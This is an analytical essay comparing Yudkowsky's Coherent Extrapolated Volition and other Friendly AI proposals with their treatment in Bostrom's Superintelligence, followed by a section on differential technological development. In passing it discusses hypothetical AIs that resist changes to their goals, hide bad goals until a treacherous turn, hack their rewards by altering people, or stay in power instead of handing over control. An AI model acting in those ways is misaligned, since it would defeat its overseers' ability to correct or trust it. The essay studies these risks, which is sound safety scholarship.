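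Yudkowsky presented CEV as an unfinished design. He began the paper by saying that its information was current as of May 2004 and predicting that it would be out of date by late June, then added that it had gone out of date in only two days. Later in the paper he wrote that he might scrap the idea entirely in 2005. He also thought that choosing something good for an AI to do was easier than designing a framework for its goals that would not kill everyone by accident.

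Yudkowsky worried that people would enjoy arguing about the choice of values so much that they would neglect the technical work. He therefore announced prices for speculating on the SL4 mailing list about what CEV would decide. Pointing out problems was free, but 48 hours of argument required a $10 donation to the Singularity Institute, and a pass until the Singularity required $1,000.

One of Yudkowsky's revisions concerns rules that Bostrom used in his book. After setting out how much agreement the AI would need before acting, Yudkowsky realised that these rules could make a poor first version very hard to replace, since replacing it would also require agreement. On page 11 he reclassified them as features of a pleasant society that people might choose later, and left open whether the starting process should include them. Bostrom quoted one of the rules, that the process should be "conservative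 about saying 'yes'", to explain CEV, and relied on the need for broad agreement when he answered critics. He doesn't mention in the main text of his chapter that Yudkowsky had made the rules provisional.

### From a plan for Friendly AI to a class of methods

Bostrom arrived at CEV from the more general problem of choosing a superintelligence's final goal. A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage could apply that goal to everything within reach, and the people who choose it are probably wrong about something important. Slavery, for example, was legal in the American South only about 150 years before he wrote. He also cited a survey of philosophers in which 25.9 per cent favoured deontology, which bases ethics on duties, 23.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and 18.2 per cent favoured virtue ethics. Since no theory had a majority, he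 concluded that most philosophers must be wrong.

Even if programmers chose the right moral theory, they would still have to settle its details. If only pleasure matters, for example, they would need to know whether two identical copies of a happy brain contain twice as much pleasure as one.

Bostrom proposed giving the AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of a list of them, an approach he called indirect normativity. He supported it with a "principle of epistemic deference": a superintelligence would probably have more accurate beliefs than ours on most topics, so we should defer to it whenever feasible. He had already written in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. The term "indirect normativity" is also older than the book, since Pablo's reading list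 in *Indirect normativity* includes an April 2012 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the phrase in its title.

Bostrom quoted Yudkowsky's definition of CEV in full and called the proposal "the main prototype" of indirect normativity. Yudkowsky had used CEV in 2004 to define what "Friendly" meant. Bostrom reframed it as the best-known form of indirect normativity and thought other forms were also worth considering.

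Bostrom also linked CEV to ideal observer theories, which Yudkowsky's paper doesn't discuss. These theories define "right" as what someone would approve of if they knew every non-moral fact, reasoned clearly and had no bias. CEV starts from actual people, so it may keep some of their bias. Bostrom pointed out that CEV need not be a theory of morality, because someone could support it simply as a good way to approximate whatever is valuable. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* likewise separates the moral theory from the proposal for what to build. Yudkowsky had separated them less sharply, writing that all he could do was take the reply his improved self would give "and call it the right answer".

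### Seven arguments become five

Yudkowsky gave seven reasons for choosing CEV. Bostrom kept four of them under their original headings and treated the other three as versions of one point, that any explicit set of rules would probably have unintended consequences.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Treatment in *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|
| Defend humans, their future and what is best in human nature | Merged |
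| Allow for moral growth | Kept |
| Don't leave humanity regretting the programmers' choice for ever | Merged |
| Don't hijack humanity's destiny | Kept |
| Don't give people a motive to fight over the starting design | Kept, with a new example |
| Keep humanity in charge of its own destiny | Kept |
| Help people | Merged |

The argument about regret lost the most in the merger. Yudkowsky thought that a short list of rules would be a mistake even if the AI understood it perfectly. He pictured human psychology as a sum of hundreds of drives and imagined programmers transferring only ten of them to an AI. The AI might keep people safe at the cost of their freedom, because freedom was not on the list. He also objected that other proposals had no way to recover if the programmers were wrong. CEV would have one built in, because the AI would predict what people would come to regret and change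 the rules before they did. Bostrom described CEV as "self-correcting" and kept the possibility that it would shut itself down, but he left out this criticism of rival plans.

Bostrom also changed the argument about conflict. Yudkowsky had asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He could not expect them to adopt his values, so he would tell them not to trust their present selves and to consult what all of humanity would want. He then took the same advice. Bostrom instead imagined a Taliban member and a Swedish humanist who both accept CEV because each is sure that better-informed people would come to share their view. Yudkowsky's programmers had similar hopes, but his example also gave people who suspect they themselves are wrong a reason to choose CEV.

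### Whether there is one answer

CEV assumes there is a fact about what Fred would want after he learned and thought more. Marcello, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 blog posts about the nature of morality, doubted this. He pointed out that small accidents, such as your mood when you hear an argument, can affect which arguments you come to trust. The order of the arguments might matter too. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and the instruction to imagine Fred thinking faster doesn't specify which one to use.

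Philosophers had found similar problems with ideal advisor theories, which define a person's good as whatever a fully informed version of that person would recommend. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single mind could compare every possible life from the inside. For example, the advisor would have to forget all the other lives to know what it is like to live in an Amish community without knowing of any alternative. Connie Rosati argued the following year that the fully informed advisor might be too different from the original person for the advice to carry any special authority.

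Yudkowsky partly anticipated Rosati's worry with a quantity he called "distance", which measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The greater the distance, the less the wish would count as a reason for the AI to do something positive. In his chapter, Bostrom addressed a slightly different objection, that even a superintelligence could not find out what people would want. He replied that we can already make sensible guesses, for example that humanity would surely prefer a future of rich and happy lives to one in which everyone sits on a stool in a dark room, in pain. An AI could start from such guesses and improve them by studying psychology and scanning brains.

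This shows that some questions have stable answers, which may be enough for a modest form of CEV. The AI doesn't have to rank every possible life to remove poison from flour, because people would want the poison removed whatever mood they were in. But the objections still apply to religion, the treatment of animals and most other things people disagree about deeply. If the AI left all of those alone, as the clause about convergence requires, CEV would prevent disasters but decide little else about the future. Yudkowsky said he would be content with something like "emergency first aid". He added that if human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

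Predicting what people would want could also do harm. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a suffering person might be conscious and suffer too. Bostrom called this "mind crime", and thought the AI could avoid it by relying on its early estimate that people would disapprove. Yudkowsky worried that forbidding conscious simulations could bias the result, especially about which simulations are conscious.

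### Whether people's wishes agree

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to shrink many disagreements because they rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that kind wishes combine better than hateful ones. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other "like the photons in a laser".

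The comparison is too hopeful. Hatred also adds up when many groups dislike the same small one, and so does indifference. Yudkowsky admitted elsewhere in the paper that if only 20 per cent of people cared about fairness, the rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or to exclude the 20 per cent from later decisions. He thought this unlikely, though he called his evidence worthless. He still refused to have the programmers block such an outcome in advance, because by fixing the result they would be taking over the world.

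As a possible safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. If the judge said no, the programmers could try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants. He thought they should have about three attempts at most, because with more they would in effect be choosing the future they liked best.

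*Superintelligence 23*, the online reading group's guide to these pages, quotes the mathematician Olle Häggström's doubt that anyone could turn human values into something coherent without distorting them. Bostrom replied that CEV doesn't have to blend everyone's values, because it acts only where they already agree. That is a good reply to the fear of an unpleasant compromise, but it is less convincing as a promise of neutrality. If a machine that could change almost anything holds back because people disagree, those who have an advantage at that moment keep it.

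The agreement between the Taliban member and the humanist is also fragile. They accept the same procedure because they make opposite predictions about its result, and at least one of them must be wrong. Bostrom recognised this difficulty near the end of the chapter, where he discussed letting people preview an AI's plans before approving them. The preview could reveal a disastrous error in the design, much as the Last Judge might. But it would also show each side whether it was going to win, and the loser might then withdraw. Yudkowsky worried instead that people would reject a good future because the preview shocked them. He compared them to Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, where interracial marriage would have repelled even most abolitionists.

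### Whose wishes count

Bostrom called the set of people whose wishes the AI consults the "extrapolation base". He asked whether "everybody" includes embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, those not yet born, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. He suggested starting with all adults alive when work on the AI begins and using their extrapolated wishes to decide whether to admit anyone else. He thought that including or excluding the human borderline cases might not change much, because there are relatively few of them.

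That argument doesn't extend to animals or digital minds, which could far outnumber human adults. Suppose that, even after extrapolation, 30 per cent of people want to protect farm animals and 70 per cent firmly oppose it. An AI that consults only people won't act. If it also consults the animals, to the extent that their wishes can be extrapolated, a large majority will favour protection, so the choice of base decides the result. Bostrom warned that the need for broad agreement could give people an "ungenerous blocking vote" against the welfare of outsiders, and that the result might be "morally rotten".

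CEV reduces the incentive to fight over the first superintelligence but does not remove it, since a selfish group could gain by excluding others from the set of people whose volition is extrapolated. Bostrom considered two excuses for excluding people. First, sponsors might claim to own the outcome because they had paid for it. He answered that their project would put everyone else at such enormous risk that only a share of the benefits could compensate them. Second, some might want to exclude people with cruel preferences. Bostrom took this fear seriously, but he suspected that those quickest to exclude others might have unusually dark motives themselves.

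Yudkowsky considered avoiding the problem by having an AI extrapolate each person separately and give everyone what they individually want. He rejected this as a starting point because the programmers would have to define, correctly and permanently, what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. An infant's volition, taken alone, might not include growing up into an adult human. He argued that a process based on everybody could later grant each person independence, while a process based on separate individuals could never change its own basic rules. But a collective process can also take irreversible steps, as in his own example of a selfish majority that excludes the minority from the procedure.

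### Rightness, permissibility and "Do What I Mean"

Bostrom compared CEV with goals that refer directly to morality. Under "moral rightness", the AI would use its superior intelligence to work out what is morally right, and then do it. If it concluded that there are no moral truths, it could fall back on CEV or shut itself down. Programmers would not have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate or how much agreement to require, and the AI would do the right thing even if humanity's extrapolated wishes were vicious. Nobody knows how to define "morally right" in code, but Bostrom doubted that CEV's phrase "grown up farther together" is much easier to define. He did not discuss the alternatives to CEV that Ben Goertzel had proposed.

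His main worry was that the right action might be terrible for us. Suppose an action is right only if no other would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then fill the universe with whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, like Muehlhauser and Helm's genie. We would all die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

Under the less demanding "moral permissibility" proposal, the AI would choose, from the actions that morality allows, the one that humanity's CEV prefers. This leaves plenty of room for human wishes if morality consists of a few basic prohibitions. But if only the best action is ever permissible, as in the example of maximum pleasure, the AI behaves as it would under moral rightness. Bostrom said he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and give up the rest to maximising pleasure. That would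 hold back only about one galaxy in a hundred billion, but a theory that permits nothing short of the maximum would still forbid it.

Bostrom then asked whether programmers could avoid the choice by telling the AI to do whatever they would have had most reason to ask for. This might mean the same as moral rightness, with the same fatal result. Telling it to take "the nicest action" seems safer only if the AI knows which sense of "nice" they have in mind and wants to act on it. The proposal therefore depends on an unstated instruction, "Do What I Mean". To make that instruction precise, programmers would have to describe what people would choose if they were better informed, had more time and could think more clearly. He acknowledged that this leads back to CEV.

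The difficulty is therefore hard to escape by rewording the goal. Moral rightness protects outsiders better than CEV but protects us less well, and both depend on an AI that interprets a vague phrase as its designers hoped. Bostrom ended the chapter by suggesting that the design need not be perfect, since a superintelligence with sound foundations could repair its remaining errors. Yudkowsky had also hoped in 2004 that a satisfactory starting process could find a better one.

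He later set CEV aside as a goal for the first general AI. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that human values are far too complex for anyone to align a machine with them on the first try.

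## Friendly AI proposals the books left out or cut down

CEV was one of many proposals for giving an AI acceptable goals or limiting the harm it could do. Kaj Sotala, a former MIRI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed these proposals in 2013. The survey was too long for a journal, so MIRI published it as a 60-page technical report with more than 250 references. A physics journal later printed a version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), which divided the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AI, and internal constraints that its designers build in.

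The survey makes a good checklist because, as a footnote explains, it was written before *Superintelligence* came out. Its authors were not outsiders, though, since Sotala had worked for MIRI and they thanked Muehlhauser for extensive help throughout the writing. The survey also has gaps. For example, it cites *Creating Friendly AI* for the meaning of "Friendly AI" but doesn't explain the design proposed there.

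The table compares the survey's main proposals for an AI's goals and supervision with the two books. It adds Yudkowsky's 2001 design and MIRI's work on decision theory, which the survey does not list separately. Daniel Dewey, who proposed value learning, and Joel Pitt, who wrote with Goertzel, first appear in this table.

| Proposal | Source | Core idea | *Superintelligence* | *Our Final Invention* |
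|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed moral rules | Asimov and various moral philosophers | Write the right laws or moral theory into the machine | Kept, with the same verdict that it fails | Rejects Asimov's laws |
| Error-correcting goals | Yudkowsky, 2001 | The AI treats its goals as guesses about friendliness | Reframed in Box 11 | Covers Friendly AI, but no mention of this design found |
| CEV | Yudkowsky, 2004 | The AI acts on what people would want if they knew more | Reframed as the main example of indirect normativity | Brief account |
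| Value learning | Dewey, 2011 | The AI learns which of many possible values is right | Kept and developed | None found |
| Reward for human happiness | Hibbard, 2001 | The AI learns to love people | Reframed as an example of failure | None found |
| Moral upbringing | Goertzel and others | The AI learns values much as a child does | Reframed as "associative value accretion" | None found as a safety method |
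| Coherent blended volition | Goertzel and Pitt, 2012 | People and AIs work out shared values together | None found | None found |
| AI Nanny | Goertzel, 2012 | A limited AI guards the world for a fixed time | None found | None found |
| Evolutionary invariants | Hall | Give AIs moral traits that competition would preserve | None found | None found |
| AIs that supervise AIs | Armstrong, Hall, Goertzel and Pitt | Trusted AIs watch the others | Reframed as "institution design" | None found |
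| Proof before self-modification | Yudkowsky, Omohundro and others | The AI proves that a change is safe before making it | No detailed treatment found | Omohundro's version |
| New decision theories | Yudkowsky and others | Give the AI a sound rule for choosing actions | Cut to a short passage | None found |

A book may still mention a proposal marked "None found". The entries for Barrat are less certain, because a book based on interviews can easily mention an idea in passing.

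### Goals as guesses about friendliness

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would make mistakes when they told an AI how to behave, so he wanted a design that could recover from them. He wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over whether to drive on the right or the left, though both want fewer accidents. An AI with the fixed goal of driving on the right would keep doing so even if the left were safer, but an AI that knew the rule was meant to prevent accidents could check the accident figures and switch.

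Yudkowsky called his way of making goals correctable "external reference semantics". An AI whose goals are correct by definition has reason to resist anyone who tries to change them, because the change would work against those goals. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, an AI designed Yudkowsky's way would instead treat its highest goals as hypotheses about friendliness, each with a probability. A correction from the programmers would then be useful evidence.

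Suppose an early mistake leaves a medical AI 80 per cent sure that it should override patients who refuse treatment. Its programmers then tell it to respect refusals. If they would give that instruction 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 5 per cent when it is wrong, the AI's probability that it should respect refusals rises from 20 to about 83 per cent.

Programmers can correct only the errors they notice. To deal with the rest, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn the "shapers" behind the programmers' moral judgements, the deeper beliefs and habits of thought that produce them. Someone might favour equality, for example, because they think moral rules should apply equally to everyone. An AI that understood this could predict their answer to a new question and spot an old answer that did not fit. "Anchors" would help the AI discover shapers even if the programmers were unaware of them.

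"Causal validity semantics" applies the same idea to the AI's own design. The AI would see its code as the work of people who were trying to achieve something and might have failed, so it could find mistakes even in the basic structure of its goals. Yudkowsky illustrated this on the SL4 list in June 2002 with an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen. The programmer shows Aileen examples from the monograph of programmers horrified to find that they have designed a goal system "all wrong". Yudkowsky thought he should have included such a conversation in the monograph. He had been trying to find a strategy that would survive any error he could imagine, though he accepted that enough simultaneous errors could break any system.

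The monograph also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would simulate itself with part of its mind damaged or biased, to see whether the rest could still recognise the problem and behave well. This might reveal a flaw the AI isn't hiding, but it offers little protection against an AI that already has bad goals and wants to conceal them. Yudkowsky relied on "unity of will", in which the programmers and the AI work towards the same ends and neither treats the other as an opponent, whereas Bostrom's treacherous turn begins with an AI whose goals conflict with those of its programmers.

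Yudkowsky also specified when each feature would become necessary. The AI needed external reference semantics by the time it could resist changes to its goals, and the complete system by the time a hard takeoff was even remotely possible. The programmers could then ask for a "controlled ascent", a temporary delay while they caught up.

Box 11 of *Superintelligence*, "An AI that wants to be friendly" (p. 197), condenses part of this design into about a page. The AI's goal is to bring about a property called F. At first it knows little about F except that the programmers are probably trying to describe it when they talk about friendliness. They give it starting hypotheses, such as that misleading them is unfriendly. The AI considers these very likely but can revise them. Causal validity semantics becomes the idea that the AI should do what the programmers were *trying* to tell it, and so correct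 their typing errors and, eventually, their deeper misunderstandings.

Yudkowsky had proposed a complete design, which Bostrom used as an illustration of how an AI might learn values. Bostrom's box on it leaves out shapers, anchors and wisdom tournaments, and no mention of them was found elsewhere in the book. Bostrom was also less optimistic. In the monograph, Yudkowsky had expected that making an AI Friendly would take little work compared with building one at all, while Bostrom calls the control problem "quite difficult" in his preface.

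There is good evidence that Yudkowsky had moved on from the design. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) describes itself as an update to the part of the theory that defines friendliness, and he later told readers to assume that anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier was by a different person with the same name. Bostrom doesn't give this as his reason for cutting the design heavily. He may also have found the vocabulary too technical or peculiar for his readers, but that is conjecture.

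### Value learning

Box 11 is in chapter 12, which deals with the "value-loading problem" of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers have chosen. *Superintelligence 20*, the online reading group's guide to the first half of the chapter, explains that the problem matters to Bostrom because limits on what an AI can do are only a short-term measure, so people will eventually have to choose its motives. Bostrom found serious problems with writing the values by hand, breeding AIs that behave well, and rewarding good behaviour. He was more hopeful about value learning, which he took from Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value".

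Dewey wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning, because a machine that learns from rewards may find ways to collect them without doing what people want. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hibbard withdrew his 2001 plan in 2012 over this problem, because the AI might forcibly alter people to make them as happy as possible.

Dewey's machine has no fixed reward to seize. It considers many possible utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes, and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

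*Σ_h P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)*

Here *h* is a complete history of everything the machine does and observes, and *U* is one of the possible utility functions. The machine uses each utility function to score every history that could follow the action. For each history, it weights each score by the probability that the function is right, given everything in that history, and adds up the results. It then weights each total by the probability of that history.

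Suppose an AI has to decide whether to clear a forest. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that people want to keep the forest and a 40 per cent chance that they want farmland. If they want the forest, leaving it alone is worth 10 and clearing it is worth −10. If they want farmland, clearing it is worth 10 and leaving it is worth 0. Clearing the forest has an expected value of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If asking people always produces a truthful answer and reduces the value by only 1, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The AI asks because its goal is to act on what people value, so it doesn't need a separate rule telling it to consult them.

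Bostrom explained the idea with a sealed envelope. Someone writes a set of values in a letter, seals it in the envelope, and gives an AI the goal of achieving whatever the letter says. The AI can't read the letter, but it can make reasonable guesses from what it knows about people, and it has good reason to learn more. Learning changes its beliefs about the letter but not its final goal, so it doesn't have the reason to resist learning that it would have if new information changed that goal.

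In Box 10 (p. 194), Bostrom wrote a version of the formula that uses possible worlds instead of histories:

*Σ_w P(w | E, a) × Σ_U U(w) × P(V(U) | w)*

The AI has evidence *E* and considers each possible world, *w*. *V(U)* means that the utility function *U* meets the "value criterion", which corresponds to the letter in the envelope. The formula leaves programmers with the unsolved problem of defining *V*. If *V* means "whatever people say they want next year", the AI could do well by persuading them to want something easy. If *V* refers to a letter already sealed, persuasion can't change the right answer, but someone has to write a good letter first. CEV could help here by describing the values the AI should look for.

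The scores also have to be comparable. If the value of farmland in the forest example were measured on a scale 100 times larger, clearing the forest without asking would be worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 1,000 = 394, and leaving it would still be worth 6. Clearing would then look far better, even though people's wishes hadn't changed. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that comparing utility functions is a problem.

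Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that a utility function describes human preferences well, because people's desires are inconsistent and change over time. But they thought value learning would probably be the most reliable approach in the long run if researchers could make it work. Bostrom kept Dewey's idea of value learning and explained it better by separating the search for the right values from the definition of what makes them right. *Creating Friendly AI* takes the same approach to uncertain goals throughout, so its central idea survived better than its vocabulary.

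### MIRI's mathematics

An AI that learned the right values could still lose them when it rewrote itself. In his 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky called for techniques strong enough to guarantee that an AI would keep its values through "a billion sequential self-modifications". Goertzel proposed a simpler safeguard called GOLEM, a structure that programmers could wrap around many kinds of AI and that would accept only changes it predicted would better serve the AI's original goal. He argued that such an AI would either keep its original goals or stop acting.

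A prediction can be wrong, so MIRI's researchers looked for proofs. They ran into an obstacle that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in an October 2013 draft. It arises when an AI that acts only if it can prove, from a set of axioms called *T*, that the action is safe tries to build a successor with the same rule and axioms. The AI can prove that its successor will do only what *T* proves safe. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it must also prove that whatever *T* proves is true.

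A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this step. It implies that if *T* can prove "if *T* proves a statement, then the statement is true", then *T* can prove the statement itself. So if *T* could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent *T* therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, and the AI can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

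The AI could trust a successor with weaker axioms, which could in turn trust one with still weaker axioms, and so on. But if only five weaker systems are available, the chain ends after five successors. MIRI was looking for agents that could trust equally capable successors without weakening their axioms at each step.

MIRI's researchers also worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. Suppose an AI and an exact copy of it must each decide separately whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Under causal decision theory, each refuses, because its choice can't affect the other's and refusing scores more either way. But exact copies will make the same choice, so they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Under Yudkowsky's "timeless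 decision theory", an agent chooses as if it were deciding the result of the calculation that both copies are running, so it cooperates.

Chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* briefly discusses decision theory, starting on page 223. It names timeless decision theory and a related "updateless" theory as candidates still under development. Bostrom warned that a flawed theory might cause an existential catastrophe, for example by making an AI give in to threats from civilisations whose existence it had only hypothesised. He suggested telling the AI to use whatever decision theory its makers would choose after long and careful thought. The AI would still need a temporary theory to guide it until it worked out which one they would choose.

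Bostrom therefore reframed decision theory as one more thing that programmers might specify indirectly. He left out the mathematics, and the book does not appear to discuss Löb's obstacle. The dates may partly explain these omissions. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a plan for a reading group on Bostrom's "near-complete draft" in the same month that the draft paper on self-trust appeared. He knew some of the people doing the work, since he thanked Yudkowsky and the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein for discussions.

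Bostrom may also have thought it too technical. His preface says he tried to write a book that was easy to read, but Box 10 shows he was willing to include formulas. Another possible reason is that the results had no clear use yet. Goertzel wrote a year after the book appeared that none of MIRI's theorems had any particular practical implications. Bostrom gave none of these reasons.

### Goertzel's alternatives

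Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but his own proposals relied less on design and more on people working with an AI over time. He still began by looking for a principle. He found "maximize happiness" inadequate, so he added growth, meaning more numerous and more complex patterns in the universe, and then choice, so that conscious beings could decide their own future.

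Goertzel and Pitt later proposed "coherent blended volition" as an alternative to CEV. They based it on a method that had helped end apartheid in South Africa. People with opposing views explored possible futures together in detail, came to understand one another, and looked for an outcome everyone could live with. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AIs to help people find shared values in the same way. Unlike in CEV, real people would have the discussion and could object to the result.

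Sotala and Yampolskiy saw an advantage in this, because the AI would not need enough computing power to simulate how everyone's values might develop. They also identified two serious weaknesses. The method fails if AIs take control before people have taught them the right values, and requiring everyone to agree is unworkable in a large group. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, ten people will all agree about 90 per cent of the time, but 300 will do so only about 5 per cent of the time.

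Goertzel also wanted to raise AIs like children. He and his colleagues studied the stages of children's moral development and suggested how an AI might pass through them. He and Pitt preferred open-source development to regulation, partly because they doubted that anyone could draw a clear legal line between ordinary AI and general AI. They argued for starting development early, while primitive tools and hardware would keep progress slow. Under their proposal, AIs would consult people as they improved themselves, and a community of AIs with similar abilities would stop any member that began to misbehave.

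Bostrom discussed part of this under "associative value accretion" (p. 189), in which an AI acquires values from experience, as people seem to. He doubted that programmers could copy the human process closely enough, because it depends on evolved tendencies that nobody fully understands. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly worried that even a fairly small difference from a normal human mind might produce values that most people would reject. The objection is reasonable, but it addresses only how the machine learns, not the teachers, the open development or the other AIs that Goertzel thought would help correct mistakes. In a later essay for IEET, Goertzel presented a "Value Learning Thesis" about intelligences that people have "raised with a certain value system" as a reply to Bostrom's very different picture of the future.

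Goertzel's AI Nanny was a more drastic plan, for an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to powerful surveillance systems and a large force of robots. It would help end disease, poverty and involuntary death, and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened humanity, including more advanced AI. After a fixed period, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI that people had designed in the meantime. Yudkowsky's 2001 monograph had described a related "Sysop", a superintelligence with no such time limit that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space.

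Goertzel and Pitt recognised that the Nanny would have to come to power ethically and might behave unpredictably. It might also be harder to build than an AI that improved itself without limit. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the plan had promise but were not sure that a Nanny's goals would be easier to define than those of an unrestricted AI. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals suggests that a Nanny whose only goal was to prevent disasters would also have reason to stay in power, because its successor might allow one. Its designers would have to make the handover part of its final goal and specify which successors it should accept.

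Bostrom's singleton could do much of what Goertzel's Nanny was meant to do, but his book does not appear to mention the Nanny or blended volition, so both count as **dropped**. Bostrom probably knew of Goertzel's work. Goertzel recalls organising a conference with him at Oxford in 2012, and the book cites a survey of AI experts that Goertzel helped to run. Bostrom doesn't name Goertzel in the acknowledgments, though he apologises there to anyone he forgot.

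The most plausible explanation for leaving out blended volition is that it needs a slow takeoff, and Bostrom thought a fast or medium one more likely. He gave no reason, so this is conjecture. It also doesn't explain why the Nanny is absent, since the Nanny is meant to delay the creation of more powerful AI.

Bostrom also included unfinished proposals. Box 12 (p. 198), "Two recent (half-baked) ideas", includes the "Hail Mary", in which people who can't specify good values tell their AI to do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want, in the hope that some of them have good values. In December 2014, Bostrom developed the idea in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* as a fallback in case CEV proved too difficult.

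## Differential technological development

Value learning, CEV and the other proposals can help only if someone finishes them before anyone builds a superintelligence. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom therefore asked whether people could change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He had first proposed this idea, which he called differential technological development, in 2002, with nanotechnology as his leading example.

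### An answer to relinquishment

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* (Dixon, 2000) reports that he raised the possibility of "relinquishment", or scientists voluntarily giving up research in these fields. Joy was most afraid of things that copy themselves, because one laboratory accident could then spread across the world.

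The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. A similar reply in *Communications of the ACM* argued that giving up whole fields would only drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. It supported a narrower kind of relinquishment, in which nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that could reproduce in the natural environment. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) objected to the assumption of inevitability because it leaves out how society alters the course of a technology.

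Bostrom took a position between Joy's and Kurzweil's in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. He doesn't name Joy in the relevant passage, but he explains what people could do if relinquishment fails. Bostrom thought nobody could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial value. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with self-copying nanobots "even a single breach could be terminal". He thought people could still affect how fast each technology developed, and perhaps which came first.

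He wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many independent powers could build them. In biotechnology, he wanted to speed up vaccines, drugs and sensors and delay biological weapons. If dangerous nanobots proved much easier to build than defences against them, he thought countries should restrict the technology until the defences were ready. As a last resort, he thought they should use force against a state that refused to join.

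The idea of preparing defences first owes something to Drexler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits his *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of safeguards for self-copying molecular machines. Drexler also founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. Bostrom wrote in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that his paper had grown out of a talk at a Foresight gathering. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* suggests a much older precedent in the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

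### The definitions of 2002 and 2014

Bostrom's 2002 and 2014 definitions are close. In 2002 he proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In 2014 he replaced "implementation" with "development". This seems to extend the policy from using a technology to researching it, but the change is smaller than it looks because the 2002 passage also discusses the rate of development.

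The later definition also emphasizes technologies that raise or lower existential risk, and includes risks from nature, such as asteroids. Bostrom kept the principle but drew different conclusions from it.

| Technology | Bostrom in 2002 | Bostrom in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Desirable to get it early | Should come before nanotechnology, but probably later is safer |
| Computing | Promote information technology vigorously | Faster hardware is probably undesirable |
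| Surveillance | Promote vigorously | Could help countries cooperate or make tyranny permanent |
| Enhancing human intelligence | Promote vigorously | Tentatively desirable |
| Brain emulation | May be a reason to want nanotechnology first | Unclear whether it should come before AI |

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could protect them from other dangers. By 2014 he thought its dangers would probably shrink if people had more time to prepare, and he had **reframed** differential technological development as mainly a reason to slow AI relative to research on controlling it.

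Muehlhauser and Salamon had already applied the idea to AI in their 2012 paper, calling it "differential intellectual progress". They wanted work on the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety to outpace work on making AI more capable. Their term suits AI better because much of the protective work consists of ideas rather than devices. Bostrom doesn't use the term in Chapter 14, but he makes the same comparison between progress on the control problem and progress on machine intelligence.

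### Why the order could matter

Scientists often say that cutting funds for dangerous research is futile because someone else will do it. Bostrom noticed that they rarely use the same argument to turn down more money. For the sake of argument, he accepted what he called the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In a note, he compared this to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring.

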